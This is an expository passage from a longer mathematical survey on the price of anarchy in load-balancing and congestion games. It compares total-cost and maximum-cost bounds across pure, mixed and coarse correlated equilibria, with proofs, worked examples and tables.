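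This is an equilibrium. For example, a job that left the fastest machine for one a row down would face a load of $3 + 16/8 = 5$. If every job moved one row down, however, each would have its own machine and a cost of 2, so the equilibrium makespan is at least twice the optimum. The same construction with a top load of 10 gives a ratio of at least 5, but it needs almost ten million machines.

The total cost is nearly the same in these two outcomes because only a few jobs are on the machines that take longest to finish. It is $4\cdot4 + 12\cdot3 + 24\cdot2 + 24\cdot1 = 124$ at the equilibrium and $64 \cdot 2 = 128$ after the move, so the equilibrium is slightly better by this measure.

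### Total cost and the spread of job sizes

When social cost is the total cost, job sizes affect the price of anarchy much more than machine speeds do. *Utilitarian Resource Assignment* (Berenbrink, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) proves that the utilitarian price of anarchy is at most four times the ratio of the largest job to the smallest, whatever the speeds. If all jobs have the same size, the worst case is exactly 4/3.

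With unequal jobs, the utilitarian price is unbounded even on identical machines. Chen and Gürel (2011), in *Efficiency Analysis of Load Balancing Games With and Without Activation Costs*, show that it is at most $\rho + 1$, where $\rho$ is the average job size divided by the smallest. Their proof also starts from the smallest job on a machine. Write $W$ for the total size of all jobs. The smallest job on machine $j$ has size at most $L_j/n_j$, and the emptiest machine has load at most $W/m$. Since the job does not want to move there, $L_j \le W/m + L_j/n_j$. Multiplying by $n_j$ and summing over the machines gives

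$$\sum_j n_j L_j \le \frac{n}{m}\,W + W.$$

At the optimum, each job's cost is at least its own size, so the total cost is at least $W$. A machine with $k$ jobs contributes at least $k^2 w_{\min}$, where $w_{\min}$ is the smallest job size. The sum of squares is lowest when the jobs are spread evenly, so the total cost is also at least $w_{\min}\,n^2/m$. Dividing the first term of the bound by $w_{\min}\,n^2/m$ and the second by $W$ gives $\rho + 1$.

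Chen and Gürel's example shows that $\rho$ is the right scale for the utilitarian price. Take 11 machines, 10 jobs of size 1 and 11,000 tiny jobs of size 1/11,000. In the only equilibrium, each large job has its own machine and all the tiny jobs share the last one. Every load is 1, so the makespan is optimal and the egalitarian price is 1. The total cost is 11,010. If the large jobs all shared one machine and the tiny jobs spread evenly over the other ten, each large job would have a cost of 10 and each tiny job a cost of 0.1. The total would be $100 + 1{,}100 = 1{,}200$, so the utilitarian price is at least 9.17. As the tiny jobs become smaller and more numerous, the ratio approaches 10, while $\rho$ approaches 11.

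This game has only one equilibrium, so choosing a better one is not possible. Berenbrink and colleagues find more generally that, on identical machines, the worst equilibrium has at most three times the total cost of the best one, but with $n$ jobs even the best one can have a total cost $n/5$ times the optimum. For the makespan, however, the best equilibrium is always optimal, so any loss comes from ending up in a worse one.

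Weighting each job's cost by its size removes this problem, because tiny jobs then count for little. The price is 9/8 on identical machines, as above. *The Impact of Selfish Behavior in Load Balancing Games* (Bilò and Vinci, 2022) reviews a wider model in which each machine's delay is its own linear function of its load. The size-weighted price in that model is at most $(3+\sqrt{5})/2$, about 2.62, and this bound is tight.

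Another remedy is to charge each job for the delay it causes to others. Li and Ma (2026), in *The Fixed-Server Locality Gap of Count–Load Assignment Games*, analyse such a charge for the ordinary total cost. A job pays its own delay plus the delay it adds to the other jobs on its server, so any move that reduces its payment reduces the total cost by the same amount. The assignment with the lowest total cost is therefore an equilibrium, and the price of stability falls to 1.

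The price of anarchy can still be large. In Li and Ma's model, each job has its own list of permitted servers and its own fixed cost for using each one. If the largest job is at most $\kappa$ times the smallest and there are at most $M$ shared servers, the worst-case price of anarchy grows in proportion to $\kappa^{1-2^{-M}}$. The exponent is 1/2 for one server, 3/4 for two and 7/8 for three. With two servers, multiplying $\kappa$ by 16 multiplies the worst-case price by about 8. Li and Ma constructed these worst cases and do not claim that such equilibria are common in practice.

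## Why do randomised equilibria raise one price more than the other?

When players choose at random, the expected total cost always equals the sum of the players' expected costs, but the expected maximum cost can be far higher than any player's expected cost. Suppose one of ten people, picked at random, pays 10. Each person's expected payment is 1. The total payment is always 10, which is the sum of the ten expected payments. The largest payment is also always 10, which is ten times any person's expected payment.

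In symbols, for any random outcome $s$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i c_i(s)\Big] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[c_i(s)], \qquad \max_i \mathbb{E}[c_i(s)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i c_i(s)\Big] \;\le\; n \max_i \mathbb{E}[c_i(s)].$$

An equilibrium condition bounds each player's expected cost. Adding these bounds gives a bound on the expected total cost. The individual bounds constrain the expected maximum much less, because a different player can be worst off in each outcome.

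### Jobs that pick machines at random

In the scheduling game with $m$ identical machines and $m$ jobs of size 1, every pure equilibrium gives each job its own machine, so both prices are 1 over pure equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which every job picks a machine uniformly at random. Each of the other $m-1$ jobs is on any given machine with probability $1/m$, so a job's expected cost is $1 + (m-1)/m = 2 - 1/m$ on every machine, and it has no reason to prefer one.

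The expected total cost is $m(2 - 1/m) = 2m - 1$. Roughgarden and Tardos note that no mixed equilibrium of this game has a higher total, so the utilitarian price is $2 - 1/m$, which is below 2 for any number of machines.

With three machines, the 27 possible assignments are equally likely. In 6 of them the jobs are all on different machines and the makespan is 1, in 18 exactly two jobs share a machine and the makespan is 2, and in 3 all three share a machine and the makespan is 3. The expected makespan is $(6 + 36 + 9)/27 = 17/9$, about 1.89, while each job's expected cost is 5/3, about 1.67. With two machines, the expected makespan equals each job's expected cost, because the two jobs always have the same cost.

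| Machines and jobs | Each job's expected cost | Expected makespan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 5.5 |

The last column grows in proportion to $\log m / \log\log m$. When $m$ is large, the chance that a given machine receives exactly $k$ jobs is close to $1/(e \cdot k!)$. The fullest of the $m$ machines is therefore likely to have about $k$ jobs, where $k!$ is close to $m/e$. For 1,000 machines, $m/e$ is 368, between $5! = 120$ and $6! = 720$, so the fullest machine is likely to have about 5 or 6 jobs.

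Roughgarden and Tardos also consider judging a mixed equilibrium by the largest expected cost of any player. On that measure the price of anarchy in this game is only $2 - 1/m$. They see this as a drawback, because the resulting assignment is very likely to be several times worse than the optimum. Which measure is appropriate depends on what the cost means. The largest expected cost describes the worst-off job when the same jobs play every day and each cares about its average delay, while the expected makespan is the right quantity when everything waits for the last job.

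### Bounds for makespan

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved bounds on both quantities for jobs of any sizes on $m$ identical machines. Let $W$ be the total size of all jobs and OPT the lowest possible makespan. If job $i$ committed to one machine, it would expect to bear its own size $w_i$ plus the expected size of the other jobs there. The average of this over all machines is $w_i + (W - w_i)/m$. The cheapest machine is at least as good as the average one, so at equilibrium

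$$\mathbb{E}[c_i] \le \frac{W}{m} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{m}\Big) w_i \le \Big(2 - \frac{1}{m}\Big)\text{OPT}.$$

The last step holds because OPT is at least $W/m$ and at least $w_i$. The argument does not rely on the jobs choosing independently, so the bound also holds for coarse correlated equilibria.

The expected makespan is harder to bound. For two machines, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou prove that the price is exactly 3/2, compared with 4/3 over pure equilibria. Let $q_i$ be the probability that job $i$ ends up on the fuller machine, with ties broken by a fixed rule. The expected makespan is then $\sum_i q_i w_i$. Two jobs can both be on the fuller machine only if they share a machine. If $t_{ik}$ is the probability that jobs $i$ and $k$ share one, it follows that $q_i + q_k \le 1 + t_{ik}$. Multiply this by $w_k$ and add it up over all $k \ne i$. The terms $t_{ik} w_k$ add up to $\mathbb{E}[c_i]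 - w_i$, which by the bound above is at most half the total size of the other jobs. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{makespan}] \le \Big(\frac{3}{2} - q_i\Big) W + \Big(2q_i - \frac{3}{2}\Big) w_i.$$

If some job has $q_i \ge 3/4$, substituting $W \le 2\,\text{OPT}$ and $w_i \le \text{OPT}$ shows that the expected makespan is at most $\frac{3}{2}\text{OPT}$. Otherwise, it is at most $\frac{3}{4}W$, which is again at most $\frac{3}{2}\text{OPT}$.

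Randomness does not always increase the loss. For two machines with speeds 1 and $s$, where $s$ is at most the golden ratio, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou give a mixed equilibrium whose expected makespan is $1 + s/(1+s)$ times the optimum. When $s$ equals the golden ratio, this is about 1.618, which pure equilibria also reach.

For $m$ identical machines, the worst-case price grows in proportion to $\log m/\log\log m$. The game with $m$ unit jobs gives the lower bound, and later work proved the matching upper bound. Over pure equilibria the price is always below 2. If the machines can have different speeds, the worst-case price grows in proportion to $\log m/\log\log\log m$, as Czumaj and Vöcking (2002) proved in *Tight bounds for worst-case equilibria*. Over pure equilibria it already grows in proportion to $\log m/\log\log m$, so randomness makes a much smaller difference than it does for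 identical machines.

Mavronicolas and Spirakis (2007), in *The Price of Selfish Routing*, concentrate on fully mixed equilibria, in which every job gives every machine a positive probability. On identical machines, each job must then choose uniformly, so standard results about throwing balls into bins at random apply. With $n$ jobs and $n$ machines, their bound on the price is $3 \ln n / \ln\ln n$, rounded up, plus 1. For $n = 1{,}000$ this is 12. If there are far more jobs than machines (at least $16\,m \ln n$ jobs on $m$ machines), the price is at most about 3/2 times the ratio of the largest job to the average job.

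Fully mixed equilibria are not always the worst, even though they make collisions most likely. Gairing and colleagues had conjectured that they were the worst for identical machines, but Fischer and Vöcking found a counterexample in *On the Structure and Complexity of Worst-Case Equilibria*. They conclude that the fully mixed equilibrium can't be used to approximate the price of anarchy within reasonable factors, so bounds for fully mixed equilibria do not automatically apply to other equilibria.

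### Why bounds on total cost survive randomness

Many proofs about total cost share one form, which Roughgarden (2015) calls a smoothness argument in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*. A game is smooth with constants $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu < 1$ if, for every two outcomes $s$ and $s^*$,

$$\sum_i c_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C_{\text{sum}}(s^*) + \mu\, C_{\text{sum}}(s).$$

On the left, each player in turn switches alone from its action in $s$ to its action in $s^*$, and we add up the costs the players would face after switching. If $s$ is a pure equilibrium and $s^*$ is an optimum, then

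$$C_{\text{sum}}(s) = \sum_i c_i(s) \le \sum_i c_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C_{\text{sum}}(s^*) + \mu\, C_{\text{sum}}(s).$$

The first inequality holds because no player gains by switching. Moving the last term to the left shows that the price is at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$.

Roughgarden points out that the inequality only has to hold for a single optimal $s^*$. In the game with $m$ unit jobs, let $s^*$ put job $i$ on machine $i$. If machine $i$ has load $L_i$ in outcome $s$, job $i$ would face a load of at most $L_i + 1$ by moving there. The loads add up to $m$, so the left side is at most $2m$, which is twice the optimal total. The constants are therefore $\lambda = 2$ and $\mu = 0$, and the bound of 2 is close to the true price of $2 - 1/m$.

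The equilibrium condition appears only once in this proof, when each player compares its cost with that of one fixed action $s_i^*$. A coarse correlated equilibrium satisfies the same comparison on average. For an outcome $s$ drawn from such an equilibrium,

$$\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{sum}}(s)] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[c_i(s)] \le \sum_i \mathbb{E}[c_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i c_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})\Big] \le \lambda\, C_{\text{sum}}(s^*) + \mu\, \mathbb{E}[C_{\text{sum}}(s)].$$

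Both equalities swap a sum with an expectation, which is always allowed. The bound $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ therefore holds for coarse correlated equilibria, and so for mixed equilibria too. Roughgarden calls this an extension theorem. The proof still works when some players would gain by switching, provided the others would lose at least as much in total. *The Limits of Smoothness*, by Nadav and Roughgarden, identifies exactly which distributions smoothness bounds always apply to, a strictly larger set than the coarse correlated equilibria.

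The theorem also applies to players who never settle into an equilibrium. Suppose they play the same game many times. A player's regret is its average cost so far minus the average cost it would have had by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. Simple learning algorithms make this regret shrink to zero. If every player's regret shrinks to zero, however the players choose their actions, the record of past outcomes comes to resemble a coarse correlated equilibrium, and in the long run the average total cost is at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the optimum.

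The guarantee also weakens gradually if players' choices are slightly worse than their best option. In congestion games with linear delays, the constants are 5/3 and 1/3, which give a price of anarchy of 5/2. If each player's cost can be up to 10% higher than that of their best alternative, the bound rises to about 2.9.

Randomness can still raise the utilitarian price. When each player chooses one of several parallel links with linear delays, the worst price is 4/3 over pure equilibria and higher over mixed equilibria. Roughgarden concludes that no smoothness argument can prove the 4/3 bound, since it would also apply to mixed equilibria. For congestion games in general, however, he proves that smoothness always gives the best possible bound, so the worst-case utilitarian price is the same for pure, mixed and coarse correlated equilibria.

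### Where the proof fails for the maximum

We can try the same proof with the maximum cost. Suppose that, for every player $i$ and every two outcomes $s$ and $s^*$,

$$c_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C_{\max}(s^*) + \mu\, C_{\max}(s).$$

At a pure equilibrium $s$, let $h$ be the worst-off player. Then

$$C_{\max}(s) = c_h(s) \le c_h(s_h^*, s_{-h}) \le \lambda\, C_{\max}(s^*) + \mu\, C_{\max}(s),$$

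so the egalitarian price over pure equilibria is at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$.

If $s$ is random, the worst-off player $h(s)$ depends on the outcome, and the proof would need the step

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c_{h(s)}(s)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[c_{h(s)}(s^*_{h(s)}, s_{-h(s)})\big].$$

The equilibrium condition doesn't imply this. It compares one fixed player's average cost with the average cost of a fixed action, and that average includes outcomes in which the player does well. The step above instead selects whichever player did badly in each outcome. When two of the three jobs in the earlier example land on the same machine, either would do better on an empty one. But each job chooses before it knows where the others are, and at that point switching machines would not lower its average cost.

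What remains of the proof is

$$\max_i \mathbb{E}[c_i(s)] \le \lambda\, C_{\max}(s^*) + \mu\, \mathbb{E}[C_{\max}(s)].$$

If $\mu = 0$, this bounds the largest expected cost. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's argument for identical machines has this form, with $\lambda = 2 - 1/m$, except that each job considers moving to a random machine instead of its machine in $s^*$. If $\mu$ is positive, the expected maximum on the right can exceed the quantity on the left, so we can't absorb it into the left side. Replacing the expected maximum with $n$ times the largest expected cost gives a bound only if $\mu$ is below $1/n$.

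Another possible route is to keep the sum on the left of the smoothness inequality and put the maximum on the right. Roughgarden's proof allows any social cost that is at most the sum of the players' costs, which the maximum always is. The constants are useless, though. In the game with $m$ unit jobs, let $s$ and $s^*$ be the same assignment, with one job per machine. The left side is $m$ and the right side is $\lambda + \mu$, so the inequality requires $\lambda + \mu \ge m$. For $0 \le \mu < 1$, the bound $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ is then at least $m$, and the makespan can never be more than $m$ times the optimum anyway.

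### Makespan when players learn

The gap widens when players' choices can depend on one another. One of Roughgarden's examples has four players who each choose one of six machines. If they choose independently and uniformly at random, each has an expected cost of 3/2, and the expected makespan is about 1.82. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, exactly two players always share a machine and the other two are alone, with the pair and the machines chosen at random. Each player's expected cost is still 3/2, so the expected total cost is the same, but the makespan is always 2.

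*Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2008) shows how large this effect can become. The price of total anarchy is the worst average social cost of players whose regret tends to zero, divided by the optimum. For total cost in congestion games with linear delays, it is 5/2, the same as for pure equilibria. For makespan on two identical machines, it is 3/2, the same as for mixed equilibria, because the proof for mixed equilibria does not rely on players randomising independently. With $n$ identical machines, however, the price of total anarchy for makespan is at least of the order of $\sqrt{n}$.

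Their example has $n$ machines and $n$ unit jobs, divided into groups that take turns sharing machine 1. Their groups have $\sqrt{n}/2$ jobs, but groups of $\sqrt{n}$ also work. With 100 machines, that makes ten groups of ten. In each round, one group shares machine 1 and the other 90 jobs each have a machine to themselves, rotating among the other machines from round to round. A job has cost 10 in one round out of ten and cost 1 in the others, so its average cost is 1.9. If it moved permanently to one of the other machines, it would find another job there 90% of the time, so its average cost would again be 1.9. Machine 1 would be much worse. So no job has any regret, yet the makespan is 10 in every round.

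| 100 unit jobs on 100 machines | Expected total cost | Expected makespan |
|---|---|---|
| One job per machine | 100 | 1 |
| Every job picks at random | 199 | 4.2 |
| Groups of ten take turns | 190 | 10 |

The groups have a lower total cost than the jobs that pick at random, and more than twice the makespan.

The example is almost the worst possible for this game. Suppose the fullest machine has $M$ jobs. Those jobs have cost $M$ each and the rest have cost at least 1, so the total is at least $M^2 + (n - M) = n + M(M-1)$. At a coarse correlated equilibrium, each job's expected cost is at most $2 - 1/n$, so the expected total is at most $2n - 1$. Hence $\mathbb{E}[M(M-1)] \le n - 1$, and the expected makespan is less than $\sqrt{n} + 1/2$. For 100 machines, the worst expected makespan therefore lies between 10 and 10.5.

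Blum and colleagues constructed their schedule by hand, so it shows that low regret permits a makespan this bad, but not that a particular learning algorithm would produce it. In a mixed equilibrium, every machine that a job uses has a low expected load, and because the jobs choose independently, the actual loads are rarely far from the expected loads. In the schedule, machine 1 has an average load of 10 and the jobs arrive there together.

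The problem also shrinks when each machine has many small jobs. With $n$ unit jobs on $m$ identical machines, each job's expected cost is at most $n/m + 1$ at a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the expected sum of squared loads is at most $n^2/m + n$. If every load were average, the sum would be $n^2/m$, so the squared deviations from the average add up to at most $n$ in expectation. The expected load on the fullest machine is then at most $\sqrt{n}$ above the average, and the egalitarian price is at most $1 + m/\sqrt{n}$. For a million jobs on 100 machines, this is 1.1. Blum and colleagues prove similarly that the price for total cost tends to 1 when there are far more players than machines, even if the machines differ in speed by a limited factor.

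Blum and colleagues note that the price of total anarchy on identical machines is only 2 if social cost is the largest expected cost of any job. They similarly show that when $k$ souvenir sellers choose where to stand and compete for $n$ tourists, a seller without regret earns at least $n/(2k-2)$ on average, a little over half of an equal share, whatever the other sellers do. Both bounds limit how badly any particular player fares on average over time.

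### Later methods that include the maximum

*When Smoothness is Not Enough* removes the condition that the social cost be at most the sum of the players' costs. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) calls this generalised smoothness and proves that it gives stronger bounds than the original version whenever both apply. The idea is to look at how much the players' costs would change if they switched:

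$$C(s) + \sum_i \big[c_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) - c_i(s)\big] \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s).$$

At a coarse correlated equilibrium, the sum in the middle is never negative in expectation, so $\mathbb{E}[C(s)]$ is at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the optimum. Here $C$ can be any social cost, including the maximum.

A bound of this kind covers every coarse correlated equilibrium, so no choice of constants can bring it below 10 in the game with 100 unit jobs. A proof that pure or mixed equilibria do better has to use a property that not all coarse correlated equilibria have, such as independence between the players' random choices.

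Bilò uses a different technique, based on linear programming duality, in *On the Robustness of the Approximate Price of Anarchy in Generalized Congestion* (2014). He proves that, for several utilitarian and egalitarian social costs, the worst-case price over coarse correlated equilibria equals the worst-case price over pure equilibria. The result also holds for approximate equilibria.

Bilò's theorem is compatible with the makespan results because it concerns the worst case over a very broad class of congestion games, in which pure equilibria can already be very bad. For example, in the network of stages that Christodoulou and Koutsoupias describe, a pure equilibrium with 91 players has an egalitarian price of 10, about as bad as 100 jobs taking turns on machine 1. On identical machines alone, the result depends on how we define the egalitarian cost of a random outcome. If it is the largest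 expected cost, the worst case over all numbers of machines is 2 for both pure and coarse correlated equilibria. If it is the expected makespan, the worst case is 2 for pure equilibria and unbounded for mixed ones.

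## What happens when routes share links?

In the scheduling game, each job uses one machine. In a congestion game, each player uses a set of links, such as the roads on a route, and the player's cost is the sum of the delays on those links. Two players may share only one link, so a player with a long route can share each link with different players. If delays are linear, the total cost at a pure equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible total for any number of players $N$, but the maximum cost can be about $\sqrt{N}$ times the lowest possible maximum.

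Each player has its own list of routes, and the delay on link $e$ is $a_e x + b_e$ when $x$ players use it, with $a_e$ and $b_e$ nonnegative. Write $x_e(s)$ for the number of players on link $e$ in outcome $s$. Then

$$c_i(s) = \sum_{e \in s_i} \big(a_e x_e(s) + b_e\big), \qquad C_{\text{sum}}(s) = \sum_e x_e(s)\big(a_e x_e(s) + b_e\big).$$

Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that these games always have a pure equilibrium. His proof uses a quantity called the potential. Each link contributes the sum of the delays it would have with one user, two users and so on up to its current number, and the potential is the total over all links. When a player changes route, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. Every improving move therefore lowers the potential, and since there are finitely many outcomes, the moves must stop at a pure equilibrium.

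### The bound of 5/2 on total cost

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias and, independently, Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, proved in 2005 that the worst-case utilitarian price over pure equilibria is exactly 5/2. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias start from an inequality that holds for all nonnegative whole numbers $y$ and $z$:

$$y(z+1) \le \tfrac{5}{3}y^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}z^2.$$

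We can check the inequality by multiplying by 3 and rearranging, which gives $5y^2 + z^2 - 3yz - 3y \ge 0$. For $y = 0$ the left side is $z^2$. For $y = 1$ it is $(z-1)(z-2)$, which is never negative when $z$ is a whole number. For $y \ge 2$ its minimum over real $z$ is $y(11y/4 - 3)$, which is positive.

Let $s$ be a pure equilibrium and $t$ any other outcome. If player $i$ switched from $s_i$ to $t_i$, each link on the new route would have at most one more user than before. The player does not gain by switching, so

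$$c_i(s) \le \sum_{e \in t_i} \big(a_e (x_e(s) + 1) + b_e\big).$$

When we add this up over all players, link $e$ appears once for each of its $x_e(t)$ users in $t$. Applying the inequality to each link, with $y = x_e(t)$ and $z = x_e(s)$, gives

$$C_{\text{sum}}(s) \le \sum_e x_e(t)\big(a_e(x_e(s)+1) + b_e\big) \le \tfrac{5}{3}\,C_{\text{sum}}(t) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{sum}}(s),$$

and therefore $C_{\text{sum}}(s) \le \frac{5}{2}\,C_{\text{sum}}(t)$. This is a smoothness argument, so it also covers mixed and coarse correlated equilibria. The first version of the result gave only 2.618 for mixed equilibria, because it used a weaker inequality that allows fractions. In a second paper, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, applied the whole-number inequality to each possible outcome separately and brought the bound down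 to 5/2.

The two sides are equal only if $y$ and $z$ are both 0, or if $y = 1$ and $z$ is 1 or 2. So in a worst case with delay $x$ on every link, each link has one user at the optimum and one or two at the equilibrium. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias build such a game from three players and six links, $g_1, g_2, g_3$ and $h_1, h_2, h_3$, numbered in a circle so that 1 follows 3. Player $i$ chooses between a short route $\{g_i, h_i\}$ and a long route $\{g_{i+1}, h_{i-1}, h_{i+1}\}$. If everybody takes the short route, nobody shares a link and each player has cost 2. If everybody takes the long route, each $g$ link has one user and each $h$ link has two, so each player has cost $1 + 2 + 2 = 5$. If player $i$ alone switched to the short route, that player would be the second user of $g_i$ and the third user of $h_i$, for a cost of $2 + 3 = 5$. No player gains by switching, so the long routes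 are an equilibrium, and both prices are 5/2.

Awerbuch and colleagues give an example in which four players travel between the corners of a triangle. According to Roughgarden's *Routing Games* (2007), the players' costs are 3, 3, 2 and 2 at the bad equilibrium and 1 each at the optimum. The utilitarian price of anarchy is therefore 10/4, or 5/2, and the egalitarian price is 3.

The bound requires that $b_e$ not be negative. If we change the delay in the three-player game to $x - 1$, a lone user of a link has no delay, so the short routes have zero delay. The long routes have a delay of 2 each and are still an equilibrium, because a player who switched to the short route would have a delay of 3. Both prices of anarchy are then infinite.

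In both examples, every player at the bad equilibrium is indifferent between staying and switching to its optimal route. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that this is no coincidence: it holds in every game that attains the worst-case utilitarian price. They measure how firmly players prefer the equilibrium by a stability margin $S$. This is the total extra cost the players would face if each switched alone to its optimal route, divided by the total cost at the equilibrium. Putting $S$ into the proof above turns the bound of 5/2 into

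$$\frac{5}{2 + 3S}.$$

If switching would raise the players' total cost by 10%, the bound is about 2.17, and if it would double their total cost, the bound is 1. Hill and colleagues use linear programming to get tighter bounds for some kinds of delay.

### How much can the worst-off player lose?

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias also bound the maximum cost. To keep the symbols down, let every link have delay $x$; the same steps work with slopes and fixed delays. Let $s$ be a pure equilibrium, $h$ its worst-off player, and $t$ an outcome with the lowest possible maximum cost, $M$. Player $h$ does not gain by switching to its route in $t$, so

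$$c_h(s) \le \sum_{e \in t_h} \big(x_e(s) + 1\big) = |t_h| + \sum_{e \in t_h} x_e(s),$$

where $|t_h|$ is the number of links on that route. Each link costs its users at least 1, so $|t_h| \le M$. What remains is the traffic that $h$ would meet. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of a sum of $k$ numbers is at most $k$ times the sum of their squares. Therefore

$$\Big(\sum_{e \in t_h} x_e(s)\Big)^2 \le |t_h| \sum_{e \in t_h} x_e(s)^2 \le M\,C_{\text{sum}}(s) \le \tfrac{5}{2}\,M\,C_{\text{sum}}(t) \le \tfrac{5}{2}\,N M^2.$$

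The third step is the bound on total cost, which holds for any outcome $t$, and the last holds because none of the $N$ players has a cost above $M$ in $t$. Taking square roots,

$$C_{\max}(s) \le \Big(1 + \sqrt{5N/2}\Big) M.$$

The second step can be exact, even though it replaces the congestion on one route with the congestion in the whole network. At the bad equilibrium in the network of stages described earlier, all the local players use the short links instead of their long paths, so all the congestion in the network is on the long-distance player's route.

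| Stages $k$ | Players $N = k^2 - k + 1$ | Utilitarian price | Egalitarian price | Upper bound $1 + \sqrt{5N/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 1.33 | 4 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 91 | 1.33 | 10 | 16.1 |
| 32 | 993 | 1.33 | 32 | 50.8 |
| 100 | 9,901 | 1.33 | 100 | 158.3 |

The long-distance player is the only one who loses, because each local player on a short path adds 1 to that player's delay and is no worse off itself. With ten stages, the average delay over all 91 players is only about 11, compared with 10 when the local players take separate long paths.

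Choosing the best equilibrium would not help. If the long paths are very slightly slower, the short path is the better choice for a local player whatever the others do, and the bad equilibrium is the only one. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias use this change to show that even the best equilibrium can have a maximum cost of the order of $\sqrt{N}$ times the lowest possible. For total cost, they prove that the best equilibrium is at most 1.6 times the optimum, and about 1.577 times in some games. A weaker bound of 2 follows directly from the potential, which always lies between half the total cost and the total cost, so the equilibrium with the lowest potential has at most twice the lowest total cost.

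The egalitarian price can also be high when players are far from indifferent between paths. Suppose the long paths have $2k$ links instead of $k$. A local player who switched to one would double its delay. The equilibrium now has the lowest possible total cost, so the utilitarian price is 1. With ten stages, the long-distance player still has a delay of 100 at equilibrium. If all the local players took the long paths, nobody's delay would exceed 20, so the egalitarian price is 5. Hill and colleagues' result that worst cases are fragile therefore does not extend to the maximum cost.

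### When everyone has the same routes

The $\sqrt{N}$ bound assumes that players can have different origins and destinations. If all players choose from the same list of routes, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias prove that the egalitarian price is at most 5/2. The worst-off player $h$ can then switch to any of the routes $t_1, \dots, t_N$ that the players use in $t$, and gains from none of them. Adding up all $N$ comparisons gives

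$$N\,c_h(s) \le \sum_e x_e(t)\big(x_e(s) + 1\big) \le \tfrac{5}{3}\,C_{\text{sum}}(t) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{sum}}(s) \le \tfrac{5}{2}\,C_{\text{sum}}(t).$$

So the worst-off player's cost at equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the average cost in any other outcome, which bounds both prices of anarchy. A player with only one route may face all the network's congestion on it, but a player who can choose any of the $N$ routes in an optimal outcome cannot face all of that congestion on every one. The long-distance player in the network of stages has a high cost because it cannot use the other players' routes.

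For $N$ players choosing from the same routes, the worst-case utilitarian price is exactly $(5N-2)/(2N+1)$, which is 1.6 for two players and about 2.29 for ten. The worst-case egalitarian price lies between $(5N+1)/(2N+2)$ and 5/2. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias did not know whether the utilitarian worst case could be reached when the routes are paths through an actual network. *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing* shows that it can.

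On simple networks, the egalitarian price of anarchy can be lower than the utilitarian one. Suppose two players travel between the same two points, and one link has delay $x$ while the other always takes 2. If both take the first link, each has cost 2 and neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium with a total cost of 4. If they take different links, their costs are 1 and 2, for a total of 3. The utilitarian price is therefore 4/3, but the maximum cost is 2 in both cases, so the egalitarian price is 1.

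If two copies of this network are joined end to end, each player has cost 4 at the bad equilibrium. If the players instead use separate links in each copy and swap links between copies, each has cost $1 + 2 = 3$. The egalitarian price rises to 4/3, while the utilitarian price does not change. This is the earlier rotation argument applied to a network. Hao and Michini (2023) prove the general version in *Inefficiency of pure Nash equilibria in network congestion games*. For any class of networks closed under joining two members end to end, the worst-case egalitarian price is at least the worst-case utilitarian price.

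Extension-parallel networks, by contrast, are built from a single link by adding one link at a time, either alongside the existing network or at one end of it, so two large networks cannot be joined end to end. If all players share one origin and destination, every pure equilibrium on these networks has the lowest possible maximum cost, even if the delays are not linear. The utilitarian price can still reach 4/3 with linear delays.

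### Steeper delays

If delays are polynomials of degree $p$ with nonnegative coefficients, the utilitarian price still has a limit that does not depend on the number of players, but it grows very fast with $p$. Hao and Michini report that this limit lies between $\lfloor\Phi_p\rfloor^{p+1}$ and $\Phi_p^{p+1}$, where $\Phi_p$ is the positive solution of $(x+1)^p = x^{p+1}$ and the brackets denote rounding down. For quadratic delays, the limit is between 8 and 9.91.

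Both prices can be high even with three players. Suppose there are nine links in three groups of three, each link with delay $x^4$. The links in each group are numbered 1 to 3, and any player may use either a whole group or all six links that lack a certain number. If each player takes a different group, everybody has cost 3. If player $i$ instead avoids the links numbered $i$, every link has two users, and each player has cost $6 \cdot 2^4 = 96$. A player who switched to a single group would pay $2^4 + 2^4 + 3^4 = 113$, so this is an equilibrium, and both prices are at least 32. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias use a general version of this example to show that both prices grow roughly like $p^p$ even when all players can choose from the same routes.

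The shape of the network matters much more when delays are steep. Hao and Michini study series-parallel networks, a class in which any two networks can be joined end to end or side by side to form another. If all players have the same origin and destination, the utilitarian price on such a network is at most $2^{p+1} - 1$, and the egalitarian price is at most $2^{2p+1} - 2^p$. For $p = 10$, the utilitarian price is at most 2,047, but it can be close to 49 million on other networks with a common origin and destination.

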